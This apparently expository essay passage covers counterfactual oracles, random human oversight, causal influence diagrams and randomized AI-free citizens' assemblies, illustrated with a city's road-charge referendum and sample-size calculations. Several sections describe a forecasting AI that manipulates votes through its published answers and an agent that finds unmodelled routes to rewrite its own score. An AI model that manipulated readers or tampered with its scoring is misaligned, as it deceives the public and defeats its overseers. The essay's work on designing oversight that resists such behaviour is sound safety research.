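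Proper scoring rules offer no protection here because most work on them assumes that a forecast can't affect the outcome, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Without it, according to *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, even strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is bounded, some rules can make the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to one that is accurate once published. They also proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, and in their simulations forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. The counterfactual oracle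 avoids this problem because it is never rewarded for a published forecast.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design on their 26 simulated companies, whose profits partly depended on the forecast. The companies' natural profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took in a row of 26 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 marking the company, and forecast that company's profit. In an erased round the company earned its natural profit, and in a published round it earned 70% of its natural profit plus 60% of the forecast.

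The network learned only from erased rounds. Its squared error fell to zero on those rounds but not on published ones. Once the network has learned a company's natural profit *n*, it announces *n*, and under the rule the company earns 1.3*n* when that prediction is published. The average squared error on published rounds across the 26 companies is then about 19, which corresponds to a typical miss of 4.4 on profits that average 12.5.

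The experiment confirms what the oracle's answers mean, but it is weak evidence that the design is safe. The network couldn't plan, and its training never rewarded it for influencing anyone, so it would not have manipulated anyone even without this design. The forecasting task was also much easier than the council's. Every company appeared repeatedly with the same natural profit, so the network could memorise 26 numbers. Its inputs didn't describe the companies, so it had no basis for forecasting the profit of a twenty-seventh. The council's oracle would need information about each vote, such as early polls and the cost to households, so that it could learn something about the road charge from erased votes on other subjects.

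### Random checks and ordinary machine learning

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar scheme for supervising machines that make too many decisions for people to check. Each time the system needs human judgement, it has a small random chance, say 0.001%, of consulting a person, who receives the relevant context and can take as long as necessary. Whether or not it consults anyone, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. Christiano calls this a human in the "counterfactual loop".

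At a probability of 0.001%, about ten decisions in a million would reach a person. Because consultations would be so rare, it would be acceptable for each one to be slow and expensive. Christiano says a whole democracy could take the person's place, though with some practical difficulties. A city could let its AI settle small planning applications by predicting what a residents' assembly would decide, while the council convened a real assembly for a few applications chosen at random. The city would need a much higher probability, because it makes far fewer decisions than a trading system or a warehouse full of robots. Christiano argues that the probability should not fall to zero, because people who are almost never consulted forget how to do the job and the predictor needs examples to learn from.

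In Armstrong and O'Rourke's referendum, the residents always vote, and the draw decides only whether they see a forecast first. Under Christiano's scheme, they usually decide nothing, and a prediction of what they would decide is used instead. This saves them a great deal of time, but if the predictor is wrong about an application that no assembly considers, no vote will reveal the mistake.

Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that the scheme is close to what engineers already do. They usually train a system on labelled examples and then deploy it. The system may then go wrong because the world has changed, or because the examples contained an accidental pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. Christiano's remedy is to keep training the system on a random subset of real cases, selecting each case only after the system has dealt with it. If the system can't predict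 the selection, the selected cases can't differ systematically from the others, so a system that behaves well on them must behave well on the rest. This guarantee is strong for typical behaviour but weaker for rare disasters, because checking ten decisions would probably miss a mistake that occurs in one decision out of a million.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains the oracle in the same terms. Erasing an answer simply means selecting that round for training. The rest of the design then translates as follows:

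- **Supervised training.** The system learns by reducing the distance between its answer and a recorded correct answer, the *label*. For the referendum, the label is the official count.
- **Independent labels.** The answer stays sealed until the label exists. The people who produce the label may see the question, but not the oracle's answer.
- **Online learning.** Training never stops, so the system can eventually adjust as the city changes, although it may perform badly while it does.
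- **Random selection.** Any round might become a training round, and the system can't tell which.

On this view, the council needs a forecasting model, a sealed store for its answers and a training set containing only votes held without a forecast. But Wei Dai doesn't accept Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of the design as safe, partly because training might produce a system with a goal other than accuracy in the current round.

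The reward isn't essential either. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) replaces it with a program that predicts the next result from a history of past forecasts and results. The history includes a special mark wherever an erasure took place. To get a counterfactual forecast, the operators add the mark to the end of the history and have the program predict the next result. Armstrong suggests also getting a prediction without the mark, and using the gap between the two to judge how far the forecast could manipulate people. For the road charge, the predictions would be 54% with the mark and 60% without it. The 6-point gap is the effect of announcing 60%, so using it would overstate the effect of announcing 54%, which is 2.4 points.

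*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a version for large predictive models. The operators ask the model to predict a world in which a random number generator has produced the number that means they will ignore the model's output. If the number is truly random, even a deceptive AI can't manipulate it.

Medical statisticians have proposed much the same training set for a different reason. If a doctor prescribes a drug because a computer score shows that a patient is likely to have a heart attack, the drug may prevent the heart attack. A new model trained on such patients will then underestimate how dangerous their symptoms are. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes withholding the score from a group of patients and training the next model on that group alone. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't be used instead, because the score may be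 the reason they weren't treated. The paper concedes that withholding a useful score looks ethically doubtful, but argues that the harm from inaccurate predictions then falls only on the holdout group, whereas every alternative makes the scores inaccurate for everyone.

### Separating the incentive from the ability

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use *causal influence diagrams* to explain why the oracle gains nothing from manipulation. Separate shapes in the diagram represent the system's decision, its reward, and everything else that matters. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first affects the second. A system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward, and it can influence that thing only if a chain of arrows leads there from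 its decision.

An ordinary forecaster's answer affects the vote, because voters read it, and the vote affects the forecaster's reward, because the scorer compares the answer with the result. The forecaster therefore has both the incentive and the ability to influence the vote. Everitt and colleagues divide the counterfactual oracle's work into two modes. In *read mode*, people see the answer but the reward is always zero, so the vote can't affect the reward. In *reward mode*, the scorer checks the answer but nobody sees it, which prevents it from affecting the vote.

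| | Does the answer affect the vote? | Does the vote affect the reward? | Position of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecaster | Yes | Yes | Incentive and ability |
| Oracle in read mode | Yes | No | Ability without incentive |
| Oracle in reward mode | No | Yes | Incentive without ability |

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the oracle in a single diagram with two copies of the world. The answer affects the actual vote, but the reward depends only on the counterfactual vote, in the copy where nobody reads the answer. The oracle should act as if it were in this situation, and randomly alternating between modes is a practical way to train it to do so.

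The argument depends on the diagram being accurate. If the oracle could affect the scorer's computer or the draw, the diagram would be missing arrows. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that a system may find influences its designers left out. They give the example of *Super Mario*, where the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary computer code, which a player could in principle use to rewrite the score.

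### Erasing the answer only in the AI's model

Each erasure deprives the council of a forecast it wanted to use. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle whose answers never have to be erased. It learns a model of the world from experience and uses the model to build a *planning world*, a simulation in which it tries out possible answers. Whatever answer it tries, the people in the simulation see a blank screen. The oracle picks the answer that best predicts what those people do, then shows it to real people. Since nobody in the planning world reads the answer, the oracle gains nothing by picking one that would influence its readers.

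The model has to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen, but in the real world the screen is never blank. Holtman observes that Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures solve this problem by supplying real examples, much as other learning systems occasionally take random actions to explore. A more sophisticated system could instead learn from occasions when the screen showed the answer to a different question, since voters learn as little about the road charge from a forecast about library opening hours as from a blank screen.

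This substitute rests on two assumptions that could fail in the city. The first is that voters treat a missing forecast like an irrelevant one. If the council has published a forecast before every referendum for ten years, voters who suddenly don't get one might become suspicious or turn to another forecaster. The second is that votes without a relevant forecast resemble votes with one. The council will probably ask for forecasts of its most contested votes, so its evidence of how people behave without a forecast would come from less contested ones. Randomly erasing real forecasts would remove the second problem and would at least let the council observe how voters react when a forecast is missing.

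*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent design that also removes the incentive without erasing anything. The predictor learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed dataset. The effects of its published predictions never feed back into the same training run, although they may enter the data for a later one. The predictor treats publication as an outside intervention, so its operators can ask what would happen if they published a particular forecast. If several forecasts would each come true if published, a separate program chooses among them by written rules that people can audit.

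In principle, the council could also ask such a predictor what would happen if no forecast were published. Bengio and colleagues' training method would give the predictor no incentive to slant its reply. But if every vote in its data had followed a published forecast, it would have to infer the 54% from what it had learned about voters in general, and the council would have no vote without a forecast to check that figure against. Withholding some forecasts at random would therefore help this predictor as much as it would help the oracle.

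### Which questions the oracle can answer

The automatic scorer must be able to score the answer, so the council must specify the question completely in advance. The council could ask what percentage will vote for the charge, but not whether the charge is fair. When Armstrong ran a competition for good oracle questions, he had to remind people that every entry needed an automated way to check the answer. The outcome also has to arrive soon enough to be useful for training, and a forecast of the charge's effect on the city's air in 2060 would stay sealed until then.

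Within those limits, the council can ask several questions at once, and Armstrong and O'Rourke do this by adding up the scores for the questions under a single erasure event. They also show how to ask which of several outcomes is most likely and how likely it is. If the function *g* in their scoring recipe both rises and curves upwards, the oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome and giving its true probability.

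Questions about a policy are harder, because someone has to try the policy on the erased occasions. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, doctors give the treatment and the scorer learns the result. Similarly, if the council asks how much traffic a road charge would remove, but would introduce the charge only after reading an encouraging forecast, no erased occasion would include a charge, so the oracle would have no incentive to predict its effect correctly.

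The remedy is to commit in advance to trying the options at random. In the *Contest* announcement (2019), Armstrong imagines funders choosing between research teams. If the draw erases the oracle's answer, the funders pick two teams at random, support both for a year and compare them. This lets them ask the oracle to predict which team would beat the others most consistently. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Chen and colleagues showed more generally in 2011 that a decision maker can get accurate forecasts for every option by being willing to choose each with some probability. A council could accept that for the timing of traffic lights, but would find a tax chosen by lot much harder to defend.

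The counterfactual oracle is particularly well suited to warnings. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want the forecasts to prove false, because they intend to prevent what the forecasts describe. If the oracle predicts nine serious accidents at a junction next year, assuming nobody reads the forecast, the city can rebuild the junction to prevent them. A forecast that accounted for its own effect might predict two accidents, and the city could mistake that for a reason to leave the junction alone.

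When the council can't withhold an answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which has to choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. People always read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. This works well if publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. For a charge with 80% support, "it will pass" is probably right whether or not anyone hears it. For a charge with 51% support, publishing either "it will pass" or "it will fail" might make it come true, and the oracle would then be deciding the vote.

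*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle in Armstrong's competition used it to automate or speed up difficult human work, by asking what people would produce if they did the work themselves. The council could ask what an assembly of a hundred residents would decide about the road charge after six weekends of discussion. If the draw doesn't erase the answer, the council has a forecast of the assembly's decision the same afternoon. If the draw erases it, the council has to convene the hundred residents, keep the AI out of their discussions and record their vote for the scorer.

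## Setting up randomized AI-free assemblies

The council can also hold AI-free assemblies without an oracle and use their votes directly as its record of what residents decide without the AI.

The protocol combines existing practices and ideas. Organisers of citizens' assemblies already recruit by lot, and researchers have randomly assigned groups to deliberate with or without an AI. The reason for keeping the records comes from Christiano's suggestion of consulting people on randomly chosen cases. But nobody appears to have explicitly proposed that a city keep some assemblies free of AI as an ongoing reference for what its residents want.

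The closest real event took place at the University of Turku in Finland in April 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) reports that 470 students met online in 86 small groups, each of which wrote three recommendations on how the university should regulate AI. AI agents supported only some of the groups, according to the University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study*. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues) explains that the experiment separately varied whether students used AI to learn about the subject and whether they used it to combine their viewpoints. The researchers wanted to know how AI changes knowledge, attitudes and trust, and they left those results for later publications. They did not intend the groups without AI to set a standard for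 an AI to follow.

### The protocol

For the road charge, the steps would be:

1. The council publishes the question, the ballot, the timetable and a list of the uses of AI that it will remove.
2. It recruits residents by lot and asks each of them for their present view of the charge.
3. It divides them into assemblies at random.
4. It draws lots to decide which assemblies are AI-free.
5. All the assemblies meet during the same weeks, for the same number of hours, with equally experienced facilitators and access to the same experts.
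6. Every member votes by secret ballot before any assembly's result becomes public.

Recruitment by lot still depends on who accepts. For an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, described in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. These volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The organisers then picked 40 members in a weighted draw that favoured underrepresented groups, which partly corrected the imbalance.

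The second draw, between assisted and AI-free work, keeps the comparison between 54% and 62% fair, but it doesn't further correct for differences in who volunteers. If drivers rarely volunteer, both figures will be too high for the city as a whole.

Quotas for age, sex and party may not solve this. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) simulated selecting panels from 1,151 British survey respondents. Panels that met demographic and party quotas matched the pool's level of concern about climate change no better than simple random samples did. Only a quota for climate concern made a substantial difference. The council should therefore set a quota for residents' initial views on the charge, which is one reason to ask for them in step 2.

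People also drop out between selection and the first meeting. At Turku, the organisers selected 591 students and 121 of them never took part. If residents who distrust AI leave when they learn that their assembly will use it, the assisted assemblies will end up with fewer such residents than the AI-free ones. Members should therefore find out which kind of assembly they are in only after they arrive, and the council should compare the dropout rates afterwards.

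The secret ballot matters because it produces numbers that can be compared across groups. The Turku groups sought consensus and produced 258 recommendations, which the organisers condensed into six messages. That is useful advice for a university, but it doesn't allow a numerical comparison between groups. Confidential answers also free people from pressure to go along with the group, as Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Without secrecy, one persuasive member could turn a small effect of the AI into a unanimous vote.

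### What the lots should assign

The council could draw lots among individual residents, among discussion tables, among whole assemblies, among districts or among issues.

| Unit | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Gives the most units for a given number of residents | Members with the AI talk to members without it |
| Table | All tables share one venue, one timetable and one panel of experts | Tables mix in plenary sessions and at meals |
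| Assembly | The whole discussion goes without the AI | Needs many separate meetings |
| District | Neighbours are all in the same condition | A city has few districts, and they differ widely |
| Issue | Works even when everyone receives the same AI output | Shows an average across issues, not the result for the road charge |

Randomizing smaller units gives more precise results for the same money, but an argument that the AI supplied to one member will reach everyone at the table within minutes. The council should choose the smallest unit that contains most of this influence. For a deliberation that lasts several weekends, the assembly is the natural choice. Randomizing districts makes sense if the AI's material also circulates in the neighbourhood, and randomizing issues suits forecasts published to the whole city. The number of assemblies the council needs is a separate calculation that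 depends on how much they differ from one another.

The council could instead convene one assembly and switch the AI off at random times. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two similar studies. Each group went through three rounds, with up to five minutes of live discussion in each. Each round had a different condition, in random order, and the conditions included having an AI facilitator and having none. Comparing rounds within a group is easier than comparing two different groups, because a group that is unusually generous or quarrelsome is so in every round.

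Random switching between assisted and unassisted rounds works best when the AI's influence ends with the round. Members will remember a briefing from an earlier round, and even on a new subject they may keep a way of arguing they picked up from it. For a single question that takes weeks, the council therefore needs parallel assemblies. Random switching would suit a standing panel that decides many small, unrelated matters, such as grants to local clubs. The council should still check whether unassisted decisions made just after an assisted round differ from other unassisted decisions.

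### Which assembly's vote counts

The rule for turning votes into a decision also affects how people vote. If only the assisted assemblies' votes count and the AI-free ones exist for reference, members of the AI-free assemblies have less reason to read the briefings or listen to opponents. Fishkin and colleagues describe the same problem among ordinary citizens, who have little incentive to study an issue when theirs is one opinion among millions. Members of a small assembly are motivated because each opinion carries weight. If the AI-free assemblies lose that motivation, the 54% will reflect lower effort as well as the absence of AI. Counting only the AI-free votes would instead reduce motivation in the assisted assemblies.

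Adding all the votes together gives everyone an equal stake, but the result can depend on how many assemblies the council chose to make AI-free. If half of the assemblies are AI-free and all are the same size, total support is 58%, and the charge fails under a rule that requires 60%. If one assembly in five is AI-free, total support is 60.4% and the charge passes.

A lottery held after the vote could pick one assembly whose decision binds the city. Every member would have the same chance of deciding, but the council would have to defend a tax that depended on a lottery. A simpler rule is to make all the votes advisory and have the council promise to publish and answer each one. The Turku organisers did much the same when they passed on all 258 recommendations in their original form, whether or not a group had used AI. In their survey, 74% of participants said one reason they took part was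 to influence the university's AI policies. The council should fix its rule before the draw and apply it equally to both kinds of assembly.

### What the AI-free assemblies must do without

An assembly can avoid AI while it meets. The Swiss participants wrote in their report that they had deliberated "without using AI", even though AI was their subject. But AI now enters assemblies in so many places that leaving one chatbot out of the room removes only part of it. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, survey these uses, and the council's list would have to cover at least the following:

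- Staff write the briefings themselves, including outlines and first drafts. The temptation to do otherwise is real, since the University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions* reports that ChatGPT produced helpful briefings on assisted dying.
- People set the agenda and choose which of the members' questions go to the experts. Chwalisz and colleagues mention AI tools that draft conversation guides and others that filter and rank questions.
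- People run the discussion. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe a Stanford platform that has no human moderator in the room. It manages the queue of speakers and prompts quiet members, and it also uses language-processing software to suggest arguments that the group has barely discussed.
- Human interpreters translate. Alternatively, the council can hold separate assemblies in each language, as Turku did in Finnish and English, and draw lots within each language.
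- Nobody shows members an AI transcript or AI captions before they vote.
- People summarise the discussion. In Switzerland, staff edited the proposals on a large screen while the members watched and corrected them.
- Experts prepare their talks and answers without AI. An expert who has already answered AI-written questions in an assisted assembly shouldn't then go to an AI-free one, so the council needs separate experts or talks recorded beforehand.
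- Members don't consult chatbots, AI search summaries or AI translation on their own phones.

The general rule is to remove any AI that chooses, words or orders what members read and hear before they vote. Software that transcribes a recording a week after the vote can't affect the result, so the council may use it for both kinds of assembly.

Members' phones are the hardest item on the list. Staff can collect them at the door, but members will have them back between meetings. The Swiss assembly met on two weekends nearly two weeks apart, and 70% of the people who answered its survey had used ChatGPT or a similar assistant in the past year. The council can ask members not to use AI for the subject and to report any use. Measuring the AI influence that remains is a separate task.

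If the council only wants to know the effect of its own AI, it could exclude only that AI and treat outside chatbots like newspapers, as part of the background to both kinds of assembly. That would be reasonable if the chatbots were independent of the council's system. But if the council's AI and the most popular chatbot run on the same underlying model, a member who asks the chatbot about road charging may get much the same arguments as those in the briefing.

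### No help, or human help instead

Removing the AI also removes the useful work it does, so the council has to decide whether people should do that work instead. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian et al., 2026) shows how much this choice can matter, because its experiment included a control group for each option.

The researchers recruited 1,173 Americans who completed the study in 391 groups of three. Each person read a short neutral text about one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Participants stated their position and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

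- Members of 128 groups talked with an *AI Reflector*, a chatbot under instructions to stay neutral and ask questions. It helped them to express their view, to separate what they knew from what they assumed, and to consider how an opponent might reason.
- Members of 132 groups did the same exercises alone, by answering three written questions.
- Members of 131 groups watched an irrelevant video, which kept the waiting time equal.

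They then discussed the policy by text with two other people who had done the same activity. The researchers had randomly assigned the activities before forming the groups, and dropout didn't differ noticeably between the three conditions.

The main outcome was discussion quality, scored on an established index that measures how much participants give reasons, respect counterarguments and look for agreement. Groups that had used the AI Reflector scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, which means about 62% of them did better than the median video group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the writing groups, which showed no detectable improvement over the video groups. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. The activity made little difference in the 88 groups without opposing views.

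The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, both guided the reflection and graded the discussions, so it might have given higher grades for habits it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked its grades against a second model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found them reliable. The council could avoid this weakness in its own comparison by having people count ballots.

The opinion results are closer to what the council needs. After the seven minutes, 30.1% of the AI participants had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The AI raised this share by 12.7 percentage points compared with the video, but by only 7.1 points compared with the same exercise without AI. A council that had only the video comparison would attribute to the AI changes that people also make when they stop and think.

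These differences had disappeared by the end of the group discussion. From start to finish, opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale in the AI groups, 0.76 in the writing groups and 0.79 in the video groups, and the direction of movement didn't differ between conditions. For participants in the AI groups, more of this change came before the discussion. Li and colleagues conclude that the AI Reflector doesn't systematically steer people. That is reassuring about a chatbot designed only to ask questions, but it is little evidence about an AI that supplies the facts and arguments in a briefing.

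Li and colleagues see it as a limitation that everyone in a group had done the same activity, because real groups would be mixed and the benefits might spread between members. For the council, uniform groups are an advantage, because any such spread in a mixed group would carry the AI's influence to members who were supposed to be free of it.

For the road charge, the equivalent of the writing exercise is a briefing written by city staff. A third set of assemblies with no briefings would show how much any briefing changes the vote. The council could leave out that set to save money, but it shouldn't use it as the only control.

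Matching the AI's help exactly is difficult, however. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* discusses the Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts statements for a divided group to endorse. It produced a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. An assembly with AI can therefore go through more drafts in an hour than an AI-free one, which would have to meet for longer to go through as many. The council could keep the members' hours equal and give the AI-free assemblies extra staff. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* left out human facilitators, partly because of the cost and partly because facilitators differ from one another. That was realistic for its five-minute meetings, since hardly anyone hires a professional for one, but citizens' assemblies normally have human facilitators. To stop differences between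 facilitators from distorting the result, each could lead assemblies of both kinds, provided that they don't repeat the AI's arguments in the AI-free ones.

Replacing an automated moderator may matter less than replacing an AI writer. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to deliberate in person with a human moderator, by video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. But the platform was designed to be as unobtrusive as possible, and participants discussed arguments that people had vetted beforehand.

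### Control groups that do not deliberate

Deliberative polls have used control groups for decades, but usually for a different purpose from AI-free assemblies. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, receive balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. The aim is to learn what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses such polls as a standard for judging how language models influence their users' views, so its approach is closely related to the AI-free assembly.

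For America in One Room, one of the best-known deliberative polls, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questionnaire at about the same times, but received no briefings and took part in no organised discussion. If a news story had changed people's minds about immigration that month, the control group's answers would have changed too, so Fishkin and colleagues could separate the effect of the event from changes in the country at large. But one of the three online deliberative polls analysed in *Beyond Polarization* (2026) had no control group, so the researchers couldn't compare its participants' opinion changes with those of people who hadn't deliberated.

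A control group of this kind can't show which part of the event changed people's minds. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues point out in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects* that the treatment in earlier polls included the invitation, the briefings, conversations at home before the weekend, the formal sessions and chats over dinner. Some of those polls also used "quasi control groups", made up of people who had declined to attend or of a fresh random sample. People who decline may differ from those who accept, so comparing the two provides weaker evidence than a random draw would.

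Some trials have separated the effect of discussion from the effect of reading. The American Institutes for Research ran one in 2012, which *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) describes. The trial randomly assigned people either to one of four kinds of deliberation, from a single two-hour session to a two-and-a-half-day panel, or to a comparison group that only received the reading materials.

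Farrar and colleagues avoided the need for a separate control group. In March 2002, 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and surrounding towns met to discuss whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. The researchers divided them into sixteen small groups and drew lots to decide which eight would discuss the airport first and which eight would start with tax revenue. Everyone answered the questionnaire again after the first session. By then, all the participants had accepted the same invitation, received the same briefings and eaten the same dinners. The two halves differed only in which issue they had just discussed, so each served as the control group for the other.

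Discussion accounted for most of the change on revenue sharing. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, participants who had discussed it shifted dramatically, while those who hadn't yet discussed it showed no change. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect, probably because people had already thought about it. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had published 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

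The road charge would need both kinds of comparison. Suppose the charge gets 48% support in a survey of randomly chosen residents who neither read a briefing nor attend a meeting. The difference between 48% and 54% is then the effect of deliberating with human help, and the difference between 54% and 62% is the effect of the AI. If the council compared the AI-assisted assemblies only with the survey, it would find a 14-point gap and couldn't tell how much of it came from the AI.

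A cheaper arrangement, based on the New Haven design, would have half of the assemblies consider the road charge with the AI and then bus lanes without it, while the other half consider the road charge without the AI and then bus lanes with it. Every assembly would provide a reference vote on one issue, and every resident would get to use the AI. But Farrar and colleagues warn that the second session is harder to interpret than the first, because discussing one issue may prepare people for the other. An assembly that had used the AI for the road charge would bring arguments about traffic from that session to the one on bus lanes. To get clean reference votes on both issues, the council would also have to vary the order of the issues and use only the votes taken before an assembly first used the AI.

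### When working without the AI is a rare event

If half of the city's assemblies work without the AI, nobody will find it strange to be in an AI-free one. People would find it strange if the city used AI for almost every decision and withheld it only once in 100,000 times, the rate in Christiano's example. Armstrong raises this problem in *Humans get different counterfactuals*. People who see an event they thought almost impossible may conclude that their whole understanding of the situation is wrong and behave erratically, or they may treat it as an embarrassing fault and switch the AI on anyway. In either case, the record no longer shows how people normally decide without the AI.

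Armstrong's remedy is to hide the rare event behind a more common one. The signal that switches the AI on has to pass two gates. The first blocks it 1% of the time, and the second blocks it with probability ε, the tiny withholding probability. People can see that the signal has been blocked but not which gate blocked it. They may know that both gates exist, so no one has to lie to them. The AI's calculations use only the blocks at the second gate.

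The first gate blocks the signal with probability 0.01. The second can block it only if the first has let it through, which gives a probability of 0.99ε. The chance that a block came from the first gate is therefore

P(first gate | blocked) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) = 1 / (1 + 99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε.

If ε is 1 in 100,000, the ordinary cause is responsible for about 99.9% of the cases in which the AI is unavailable, so people will assume that cause when they can't reach it. A 1% chance is also high enough to plan for, so the city can train staff to work without the AI and adopt a rule against switching it back on. Armstrong adds that the scheme is unsuitable when the blocked state is extremely dangerous.

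The disguise requires the city to go without the AI's help on many occasions that aren't used as references. Out of a million decisions, the first gate would block the AI about 10,000 times and the second about 10 times, so there would be roughly a thousand unused occasions for each reference occasion. In general, this ratio is 0.01 / (0.99ε), or about 1 / (100ε).

The 10,000 decisions have some value as evidence, since chance selected them and people made them without the AI. But if the council counts them, its withholding probability is about 1%, and the second gate adds almost nothing. The council also can't save money by convening a residents' assembly only after a block at the second gate, because the invitation would reveal which gate had caused the block. To keep the secret, it would have to convene about 10,000 assemblies. The disguise is practical only when the part of a reference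 occasion that takes the most resources happens out of sight, as an automatic scorer's calculations do.

It is better to withhold the AI from assemblies often enough that nobody is surprised when it happens. At the oracle's withholding probability of 1 in 20, Armstrong's first gate would account for only about 17% of blocks and would hide very little, but the city can already plan for a 5% chance.

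## How many withheld occasions are needed

A 5% chance of losing the AI may be easy to plan for, but it produces little evidence in a city that rarely votes. Christiano could suggest consulting people on 0.001% of decisions because machines make millions of them. If the council holds one referendum a year and withholds the AI's forecast with probability 1%, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that ten years pass without a reference occasion.

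Suppose the city votes more often, on twelve proposals a year, and the withholding probability is 5%. Over ten years it collects about six reference votes on average, with a one-in-seven chance of getting three or fewer. If it gets six and three of those proposals pass, the best estimate of the pass rate without the AI is 50%. The *standard error*, the typical error due to chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6), or about 20 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%, so the council has learned almost nothing about the pass rate.

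### Comparing votes with and without the AI

To measure the AI's effect, the council has to compare two pass rates, *p*₀ without the AI and *p*₁ with it. If it collects equal numbers of votes of each kind, the number it needs in each arm of the comparison is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of the cases in which the AI has no effect. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Distinguishing a 50% pass rate from a 60% pass rate takes 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384 votes in each arm. At 0.6 reference votes a year, the council would need 640 years to collect 384 of them.

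It could stop somewhat earlier, because by then it would have far more than 384 votes with the AI. With 19 assisted votes for every reference vote, 206 reference votes are enough, but that still takes 343 years. The problem is the lopsided split. For a fixed total number of votes, the variance of the estimated difference (the square of its standard error) is proportional to 1/ε + 1/(1 − ε). Compared with an even split, an unequal one therefore multiplies the variance by about

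1 / [4ε(1 − ε)],

which is 5.3 when ε is 5%.

| Withholding probability | Variance compared with an even split | Years to tell 50% from 60% at twelve votes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 64 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 101 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 181 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 343 |
| 1% | 25 | 1,649 |

Raising ε to about 20% saves most of the time that can be saved. Raising it further to 50% saves comparatively little and deprives the city of the AI's help on another 30% of its votes. Even at 50%, the scheme takes 64 years, so a higher withholding probability can't make it practical with only a dozen votes a year.

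Recording the percentage of yes votes, not just whether each proposal passed, helps more and takes no extra effort. Proposals that get 51% and 80% count the same in the pass rate. If the yes vote varies from proposal to proposal with a standard deviation of 12 points, the council could detect a 10-point shift in the average with about 12 reference votes. That would take 20 years at the original 5%, or about four years with an even split. But the result would be an average over all the proposals, so it would not show how the AI had affected the vote on the road charge.

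### Parallel assemblies and the design effect

The council can get an answer about the road charge within weeks by convening many assemblies at once. If each assembly has 50 members, ten AI-free assemblies would produce 500 votes. But those votes contain less information than 500 votes from people who never met, because one member's moving story about a child with asthma may change several minds in that assembly without reaching the others.

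The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike members of one assembly are than members of different assemblies. With *m* members in each assembly, the number of people the council needs grows by the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0, the assemblies are equivalent to random samples of individuals, and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, everyone in an assembly votes the same way, and the design effect is *m*, so 50 members provide as much information as one. With 50 members and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45.

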